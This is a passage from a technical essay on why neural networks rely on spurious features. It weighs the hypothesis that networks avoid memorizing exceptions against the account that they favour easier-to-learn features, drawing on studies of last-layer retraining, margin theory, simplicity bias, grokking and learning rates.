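| Last-layer retraining | 73.7% | 89.0% | 81.4% | 63.8% | 67.1% |
| Both | 77.6% | 89.9% | 87.7% | 71.8% | 70.3% |

### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of these networks is a linear classifier applied to the features that the earlier layers compute. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that replacing this layer alone recovers much of the lost worst-group accuracy. They train the whole network with ERM, then freeze the earlier layers and fit a new last layer from scratch. The fit is a logistic regression on held-out examples, with equal numbers from each group and a penalty that drives many weights to zero. They average the weights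 from ten such fits.

| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, new last layer | Average, ERM | Average, new last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The method needs group labels for the held-out examples, but not many of them. On Waterbirds, it used about 500 images.

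It works because the ERM networks had already learned much of what they needed. On a version of Waterbirds generated for the study, an ERM network had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, which rose to 93.7% when the test backgrounds were replaced with plain gray. A network trained only on birds against gray did little better, at 95.5%. Even an ERM network that had seen no minority examples improved from 38.4% to 94.0% on gray backgrounds. Both ERM networks could recognize the birds, but gave the background too much weight.

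Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a full image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The linear models likewise add one term for the core feature and another for the spurious one, which makes the linear analysis more relevant to deep networks. If the earlier layers compute both features, the choice between them lies partly in the last layer, which is the kind of classifier the analysis describes.

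However, a new last layer works well only if the network has already learned the core feature. Without pre-training on ImageNet, a new last layer raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 6.9% to only 53.9%. The researchers suggest that the 4,795 training images were too few to learn good bird features from scratch. On the much larger CelebA dataset, worst-group accuracy reached 85.0% without pre-training.

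They also trained networks from scratch on pairs of stacked images. The top half was a handwritten 0 or 1, an easy spurious feature, and the bottom half was a harder image that determined the label. When the top half matched the label in 95% or 99% of training examples, a linear classifier could recover the bottom half from the network's features almost as well as a network trained on the bottom half alone. The classifier could not do this when the match was perfect and the bottom half showed a car or a truck.

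Later studies both support and limit the result. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that most of the benefit of Group DRO, which trains the whole network to lower the worst group's loss, comes from better weights in the last layer rather than better core features. It also found that the choice of pre-training strongly affects the features, but that strong penalties do not improve them much on most benchmarks. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that retraining works by reducing reliance on a part of the network that computes the spurious feature. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) examined medical data and concluded that last-layer retraining can improve performance on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

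### Memorization before the last layer

The linear proof places memorization in the classifier's weights, but in deep networks much of it seems to happen in earlier layers. Feldman and Zhang tried to save computation by training a ResNet-50 once on all of CIFAR-100, then retraining only its last layer on thousands of random subsets. Only 38 images then had memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the full network. The earlier layers had already trained on every image and had given the memorized ones features similar to the rest of their class, so leaving an image out of the last layer's training data made little difference.

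Kirichenko and colleagues found a related effect on minority examples. They compared three combinations of data for training the earlier layers and the last layer. The table gives the worst-group test accuracy for each combination.

| Data for the earlier layers | Data for the new last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full training set | Balanced held-out set | 92.9% | 88.3% |
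| Full training set | Balanced part of the training set | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| Training set without minority groups | Balanced part of the training set | 89.9% | 89.0% |

On CelebA, the new last layer's worst-group accuracy rose by more than 8 points when the blond men it was trained on were removed from the earlier layers' training. The proposed explanation is that a network produces different features for minority examples it has trained on than for new examples from the same group. Plots of the Waterbirds features confirmed this, although the accuracies there hardly differed. When features already reflect memorized labels, a last layer fitted to them can classify the training examples without relying on the information needed to classify new ones.

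The proof applies only partly to deep networks, even at the last layer, because it holds the features constant when calculating how much weight it takes to fit the exceptions. A deep network can change its features until the exceptions are easy to fit, so measuring its last-layer weights may greatly underestimate how much it has memorized.

### What would test the choice between solutions

Together, these measurements make it likely that networks fit some minority examples in ways that don't carry over to new ones. The hypothesis also claims that training reaches a solution *because* that solution leaves less to memorize. Testing this claim requires estimating how much is left to memorize under both the solution training reached and the alternative it didn't reach.

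Results from Kirichenko and colleagues give a rough estimate of how many Waterbirds images each feature would leave to memorize. Their network trained on birds against gray misclassified at most 4.5% of either kind of bird. A network trained on backgrounds alone misclassified 4.8% of new backgrounds, and in 5% of the training images the background disagrees with the label. A rule based on the background would therefore be wrong about 9% of the time, so a network that uses the bird should have fewer images to memorize. The ERM network relied mainly on the bird, judging by its 93.7% accuracy on gray backgrounds, but the background still lowered its accuracy in the worst group by about 20 points. The squared-shortfall formula allows this kind of mixture, but a rule that selects only the feature with fewer exceptions does not. A network that stopped training well before its limit could also end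 up using both features.

The average memorization score over a training set equals training accuracy minus accuracy on left-out examples. For a training procedure that always fits its data perfectly, this is the error rate on left-out examples. The procedure with the lowest total score is therefore the one that best predicts new examples from the same distribution, so comparing the total scores of two rival solutions can't distinguish a bias against memorization from a bias toward predictive features.

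A better test would measure how hard the exceptions are to memorize. Researchers could train one network to recognize birds on random backgrounds and another to recognize backgrounds with random birds, then train both on Waterbirds until they fit every image. The distance each network's weights move would roughly measure how hard it is to memorize the examples its feature gets wrong, provided test images confirm that the network still relies on that feature. Researchers could then add a faint pattern unique to each training photograph and repeat the measurement at several pattern strengths. The pattern would make exceptions easier to memorize without changing how well the bird or the background predicts the label. The hypothesis would gain strong support if ordinary networks switched from one feature to the other at the strength where the two distances crossed, and if the pattern did not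 also change how quickly they learned each feature.

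## Deep networks: fewer exceptions or easier features

In the explicit-memorization model, the core and spurious features are already inputs, and the classifier only has to weight them. A deep network receives pixels or words and has to build its features during training, and some are harder to build than others. In several controlled experiments, networks used the easier feature even though it left more examples to memorize, so a bias toward memorizing fewer examples can't fully explain which features deep networks use. Ease of learning can't fully explain it either, because it doesn't account for why large models fail under reweighting.

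### The cost of building a feature

Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that training might avoid an accurate core feature because it is complex rather than noisy, but they leave that case to future work.

One way to extend their argument is to include the cost of building each feature. For a feature $f$, let $B(f)$ be the smallest squared norm with which a network can compute it, and let $M(f)$ be the extra squared norm needed to fit the examples it gets wrong. Training that minimized the total norm would choose the feature with the smaller

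$$B(f) + M(f).$$

In the linear model, both features have the same scale, so $B$ is about the same for each and the choice between them depends on $M$. In photographs, recognizing sand may take much smaller weights than recognizing a camel from any angle. A network could then use the background even if the animal's shape always determined the label.

This extension is hard to test. Without separate measurements of $B$ and $M$, it can explain any choice after the fact, since the feature that the network didn't use may have had a larger total. It also assumes that the total is the sum of $B$ and $M$. That is nearly true when each example has its own perpendicular noise vector, but a deep network may use the same units to compute a feature and to fit exceptions.

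### What the margin theorem guarantees

The 2020 proof relies on gradient descent reaching the separator with the smallest norm. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) proved a weaker result for a large class of deep networks, called *homogeneous* networks. A network with parameters $\theta$ and output $\Phi(\theta; x)$ is homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters by any positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c^L$ for some fixed $L$. Fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without bias terms (the constants that layers usually add) are homogeneous, with $L$ equal to the number of layers.

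Since scaling up the parameters also scales up the scores, Lyu and Li study the *normalized margin*:

$$\bar{\gamma}(\theta) = \frac{\min_n\, y_n \Phi(\theta; x_n)}{\|\theta\|^L}.$$

Their theorem begins at a point when the training loss is already so low that the network must be classifying every training example correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases. Any direction that the parameters settle into is a *stationary point* of the problem

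$$\min_\theta\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad y_n \Phi(\theta; x_n) \ge 1 \text{ for all } n.$$

This is the minimum-norm problem from the linear case, with the network's output in place of $w \cdot x$. A stationary point, here a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point, meets the first-order conditions that every minimum must meet. These conditions guarantee the smallest norm for a linear classifier but not for a deep network, and Lyu and Li note that it is easy to construct examples in which gradient descent does not reach the largest margin.

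This undermines the step in the linear argument that compares norms. In a deep network, a solution based on the animal and one based on the background could both be stationary points, and training could end at either one. Showing that the background solution has the smaller norm wouldn't be enough to determine which one training reaches.

Part of the linear argument still holds. By a corollary, the network's parameters at the limit also solve a linear max-margin problem, whose inputs are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to each parameter, evaluated at that limit. The network therefore fits its training data with the smallest norm possible for the features it ended up with, but the corollary doesn't explain why training produced those features. Depth alone doesn't cause this difficulty. Lyu and Li cite an earlier proof that deep networks without nonlinear activation functions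 still converge to the ordinary max-margin classifier.

The theorem also describes a very late stage of training. The parameter norm grows with the number of steps $t$ as $(\log t)^{1/L}$. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, it doubles for a linear classifier but rises by only about 7% for a ten-layer network. When Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST at a constant learning rate, the normalized margin was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell brought the margin to about 0.0012 in the same number of passes, with a training loss below $10^{-800}$.

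Practical training runs stop far earlier, often when validation accuracy peaks. The features a network uses may then depend more on what it learns first than on the solution it would approach with more training.

### Which feature the network learns first

On the rival account, networks learn the easiest useful feature first and then gain little from learning a harder one. But it is hard to define "easy" without looking at what networks learn, and researchers have not agreed on a definition. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists several ways to define a simple feature, such as one that needs few linear pieces in its decision boundary, few parameters, or only a short program to compute it.

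*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature. *Predictivity* is how often the feature indicates the correct training label, and *availability* is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. The number of exceptions depends only on predictivity. A feature with a predictivity of 0.95 leaves 5% of the examples to memorize, however hard it is to extract.

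Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, worked out how early learning proceeds in a network with two layers, trained by gradient descent on the squared loss. Each input is a sum $x = v_c + v_s + \xi$ of a core feature vector, a spurious feature vector and noise. At first the network behaves almost like a linear model, and its response to each feature grows steadily at a rate proportional to

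$$\|v_c\|^2\, \frac{n_c}{n} \;\text{ (core)}, \qquad \|v_s\|^2\, \frac{n_{c,s} - n_{c',s}}{n} \;\text{ (spurious)}.$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of examples in the class, $n_{c,s}$ is the number of those that have the spurious feature, and $n_{c',s}$ is the number of examples in the other class that have it. In the cows and camels example, 50 of the 100 photographs show cows, and grass appears with 45 cows and 5 camels. The response to the cow grows in proportion to $0.5\,\|v_c\|^2$ and the response to grass in proportion to $0.4\,\|v_s\|^2$. The response to grass therefore grows faster if the grass vector is more than about 12% longer than the cow vector.

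As the network's response to grass grows, it raises the "cow" score for cows on grass, while the response to sand lowers that score for cows on sand. Yang and colleagues prove that the network's outputs soon separate nearly all majority examples from minority ones, provided the majority is large enough and the spurious feature strong enough. They observed this in a small convolutional network trained on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which most examples of a digit have the same color. Until the end of the second pass over the data, color almost completely determined the network's output. Their method, SPARE, clusters these early outputs to find the likely exceptions, then samples examples from small clusters more often.

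A second theorem covers a slightly later stage. Let $R_c$ and $R_s$ be the noise-to-signal ratios of the two features, meaning the noise along each feature divided by the length of its vector. If the classes are balanced and the minority is a vanishing share of the data, the core feature contributes at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,R_s}{R_c}$$

to the network's output on majority examples, plus small terms. When the spurious feature is much cleaner than the core feature, the network hardly uses the core feature at this stage.

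This theory and the memorization hypothesis both predict that a smaller minority and a cleaner spurious feature will increase reliance on the spurious feature. Sagawa and colleagues varied these two properties in their synthetic data, so their results fit either explanation.

If the formula for early learning applies to weighted counts, reweighting makes the spurious term zero, and grass has no early advantage. Then neither early learning nor the statistical skew can explain why the large reweighted models in the 2020 experiments relied on the spurious feature. Memorization offers an explanation, because once a network has fit the heavily weighted exceptions using their individual details, most of the examples that still influence training come from the majority, where the spurious feature works.

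### Experiments that separate the two accounts

An experiment can distinguish between the accounts only if the easier feature leaves *more* examples to memorize. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built such a dataset in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measure a feature's simplicity by the minimum number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as possible using that feature. A linear feature needs one piece because its sign gives the label, while a *7-slab* feature needs six because the two classes alternate in seven bands along its axis.

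Each example had one linear feature and 49 slab features, mixed together by a random rotation. Each slab feature determined the label perfectly. For 10% of the examples, the researchers replaced the linear feature with a random value near zero, so its sign was wrong for about 5% of all examples. They trained networks with one or two hidden layers of 100 to 300 units.

Networks trained on the slab features alone reached 100% test accuracy. When the linear feature was also present, the networks relied only on that feature. Their test accuracy was 94.0% to 94.9%, and it fell to about 50% when the researchers randomized the linear feature. Training accuracy was 98.4% to 99.9%, so the networks had fit most of the examples that the linear feature misclassified.

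Based on the gap between training and test accuracy, networks that used the linear feature had an average memorization score of about 0.05. A network that used the slab features would have scored close to zero, and the same networks could learn those features when the linear one was absent. Training therefore reached the solution with more memorization. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight penalty for the best validation accuracy did not change this.

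The networks did not quite reach zero training error, so the hypothesis doesn't strictly apply to them, but with training accuracy as high as 99.9%, the remaining error seems unlikely to explain the result. A version of the hypothesis based on total norm is harder to rule out, because a boundary with six pieces might require a larger norm than memorizing 5% of the examples. Shah and colleagues did not compare the two norms.

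Shah and colleagues also proved that when a linear feature and a 3-slab feature both determine the label, a network with one hidden layer puts nearly all its weight on the linear feature after a fixed number of training steps, even if the linear feature separates the classes by a much narrower gap. Neither feature leaves any examples to memorize, so a bias toward fewer exceptions doesn't explain this preference. They describe the result as simplicity at the cost of margin, where margin is the distance from an input to the decision boundary. This doesn't conflict with Lyu and Li's result, because they define margin differently, dividing scores by a power of the parameter norm.

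Hermann and colleagues varied predictivity and availability separately. Each example has a core value $z_c$ and a spurious value $z_s$, which are the label plus normally distributed noise, up to scale. The input combines them as

$$x = \alpha_c z_c w_c + \alpha_s z_s w_s,$$

where $w_c$ and $w_s$ are random directions in 100 dimensions. Increasing $\alpha_s$ makes the spurious feature more available but does not change how well its sign predicts the label.

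In one setting with 3,200 training examples, the core feature had a predictivity of 0.9 and the spurious feature 0.85. Using the core feature alone would leave about 320 examples to memorize, and using the spurious feature alone would leave about 480. The calculated best rule for these data gives the core value about 2.5 times the weight of the spurious value. With $\alpha_s$ set to 64 times $\alpha_c$, ReLU networks relied more on the spurious feature than the best rule does, and the excess grew with the number of layers. In general, networks could rely more on the less predictive feature than on the more predictive one when the difference in availability was large enough.

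The researchers found a similar effect in images of a circle and a square whose colors represented the two values. A ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape's color, even when the smaller shape's color predicted the label more reliably. This might partly explain why networks use backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does.

| Dataset | Wrong labels from the easier feature | Wrong labels from the harder feature | Feature with fewer exceptions | Feature the networks favored |
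| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shah and colleagues, digit above a vehicle photograph | about 0% | about 5% | Easier | Easier |
| Shah and colleagues, linear and 5-slab features | 0% | 0% | Neither | Easier |
| Shah and colleagues, noisy linear and 7-slab features | 5% | 0% | Harder | Easier |
| Hermann and colleagues, spurious feature scaled up 64 times | 15% | 10% | Harder | Easier, compared with the best rule |

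The accounts make opposite predictions in the last two rows, and the results in both favor ease of learning. The result from Hermann and colleagues is less direct, because the best rule uses both features and they measure how far a network departs from that rule. Scaling up a feature makes it more available, but it also spreads the examples out along that feature's axis, which may make individual examples easier to memorize.

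Hermann and colleagues report that linear models showed little of this bias. This seems to conflict with the linear analyses in which a spurious feature of large scale did great harm, but the data used by Hermann and colleagues contain no noise specific to each example. All the inputs lie in a single plane and the classes overlap, so even the best linear rule gets about 9% of the examples wrong in the setting described above. Without such noise, a linear model cannot memorize those misclassified examples, so it is underparameterized in the sense of the 2020 paper.

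Availability and predictivity may also be hard to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the measured availability of a spurious feature was higher when the feature correlated more strongly with the label. Removing exceptions from a dataset can therefore make the spurious feature easier to learn and also leave fewer examples to memorize.

### Grokking and the cost of memorizing

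Research on *grokking* has compared norms directly in trained networks. In grokking, a network first fits its training set but fails on new examples, then classifies them correctly after much more training. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes this as a competition between a part of the network that memorizes the training examples and a part that computes a general rule. One part is more *efficient* than the other if it needs less parameter norm to produce scores of the same size.

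To measure efficiency, the researchers examined training runs with only one of the two parts present. They varied the dataset size and the strength of *weight decay*, which steadily shrinks the parameters during training. For scores of a fixed size, memorizing needed a larger parameter norm as the dataset grew, while the norm needed by the general rule stayed the same.

If memorizing a small dataset takes a smaller weight norm than learning the general rule, there must be a critical dataset size at which the two norms are equal. Weight decay favors memorizing below that size and the general rule above it. Near the critical size, neither has a clear advantage, and a network might combine them. At least 6 of 200 runs ended in clear *semi-grokking*, in which test accuracy rises late in training but stops short of perfect.

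Much as in the linear argument, memorizing adds norm for every example, a rule that covers many examples needs a fixed amount, and training favors whichever needs less in total. The grokking measurements show that norm can scale this way in a nonlinear network that learns its own features. They don't test the choice between a core and a spurious feature, since the alternative to the general rule is memorizing the whole dataset. Weight decay also explicitly penalizes large norms in these experiments, whereas the 2020 hypothesis concerns a bias that training has even without a penalty.

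A network that uses a spurious feature only has to memorize the exceptions, so the number of exceptions would determine which feature it favors. In the linear model of Bayat and colleagues, suppose the spurious feature is five times as large as the core feature and the noise vectors have squared length 1,000. Using either feature then requires the same norm at about 240 exceptions, or 2,400 training examples with a majority fraction of 0.9. With more exceptions, the classifier should favor the core feature, provided the noise has enough dimensions for the approximation to hold.

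This switch depends on the core feature being reliable. If the core feature is wrong on a fixed share of examples, the number of examples the model must memorize when using it also grows with the dataset, and adding more data of the same kind doesn't change which feature requires less memorization. The share of exceptions then matters more than their number, as in the worked example for the explicit-memorization model.

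Researchers could test the prediction for a reliable core feature by repeating Shah and colleagues' noisy experiment on larger and larger training sets. The number of exceptions to the linear feature would keep growing, while the norm needed for the slab features should level off. If total norm determines which features networks use, networks trained for long enough should eventually switch to the slab features. If they never switched, that would suggest they can't stop using the easier feature once they have learned it.

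### Large learning rates

The features a network uses can also change when the data stay the same. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues varied the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each training step. They trained most of their networks at a constant rate, with no penalty on large weights, until training accuracy reached 100%, so the comparison is between solutions that all fit the data.

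In their synthetic and partly synthetic datasets, the core feature determined the label and the spurious feature was easier to learn. In Colored MNIST, for example, 2.5% of training digits did not have the usual color for their class. Across several datasets and architectures, higher learning rates gave higher accuracy on test images where the spurious feature no longer helped predict the label, up to the point where training became unstable. Measurements of pixel influence also showed that the networks relied more on the core feature at higher rates. In a more realistic test, higher rates improved the worst-group accuracy of a pre-trained vision transformer on CelebA.

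Networks trained at low learning rates relied more on the spurious feature, even though it left exceptions to memorize and the core feature left none. These exceptions were the same at every learning rate, so if networks chose features only by the number of exceptions, they would have used the core feature every time.

Barsbey and colleagues propose an explanation based on how fast scores grow. Early in training, the network relies on the spurious feature and gets the exceptions wrong. A high learning rate makes its scores grow quickly, so it becomes very confident in these wrong predictions. Suppose the spurious feature gives every majority example a score of $k$ in the direction of its label and every exception a score of $-k$. With the logistic loss, the losses are

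$$\log(1 + e^{-k}) \approx e^{-k} \;\text{ (majority)}, \qquad \log(1 + e^{k}) \approx k \;\text{ (exception)}$$

when $k$ is large. With 90 majority examples and 10 exceptions, the exceptions account for about 32% of the total loss at $k = 1$ and 99% at $k = 5$. High confidence in the spurious feature therefore has an effect like reweighting in favor of the exceptions. According to Barsbey and colleagues, this produces large updates that discourage the network from using the spurious feature. At a low learning rate the pressure is weaker, and the network can keep using the spurious feature while it memorizes the exceptions.

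In support of this, they found that test accuracy closely tracked the peak share of the loss that came from exceptions during training. This is a correlation across training runs, and learning rate could affect both quantities in other ways. They say their account is far from a complete explanation.

The 2020 hypothesis attributes inductive bias to the training algorithm as well as the model, so an effect of learning rate doesn't refute it. But the effect does limit what can be predicted from the data alone. In the linear theorem, any small enough learning rate leads to the same final direction, whereas in these deep networks the learning rate helped determine which feature the network used among solutions with the same training accuracy.

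### Language models

Pre-training a language model, in which it learns to predict the next word of a text, doesn't fit the conditions of the hypothesis well. Suppose two documents open with "The cow stood on the", but one continues with "grass" and the other with "sand". No model can make both words its top prediction, so none can reach zero training error on text that contains such a pair. A language model might still trade off general patterns against memorized passages, much as a soft-margin classifier trades off its features against shortfalls. But the squared-shortfall formula comes from a classifier with two real features, so applying it to next-word prediction would be speculation.

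Fine-tuning a language model as a classifier comes closer to those conditions, because each example has one label and training usually passes over the same examples several times. LaBonte and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on CivilComments dropped slightly once models could fit all the training comments. This drop is compatible with a preference for memorizing exceptions, but also with a preference for easily learned words.

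Paren's experiments separate some of these factors, though in small networks trained on strings of bits instead of text. He compared a *transformer*, the type of network used in current language models, with a standard fully connected network. The label was the *parity* of a hidden subset of about half the bits, meaning whether it contained an odd or even number of ones. Longer strings made the rule harder to find but no less reliable. The transformers overfit less easily and resisted noisy labels better than the fully connected networks, but they had more trouble learning complex rules. On those rules, additional data helped the fully connected networks much more.

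The architecture, as well as the data, may therefore affect which features are easy to learn. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the other network at the same width setting. It was also trained with a lower learning rate, and with dropout and weight decay, which the other network did not use.

The number of times a transformer trained on each example also mattered. With 8,000 examples and 10,000 steps, a transformer trained on each example about 320 times. One with twice the width setting, given 240,000 examples and 20,000 steps, trained on each about 21 times and did worse on new strings. With large training sets, the transformers' accuracy was still low at the end of training even on the training examples, so they had neither learned the rule nor memorized the examples. Paren attributes this to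 slower optimization. Some of the slowdown remained even when he scaled the number of steps with the dataset to keep the repetitions at about 320 per example.

These results concern how fast a transformer learns a single rule. They don't show how many examples it could memorize with unlimited training, or whether repeated passes over the data would make it learn a rule with fewer exceptions instead of one that is easier to learn.
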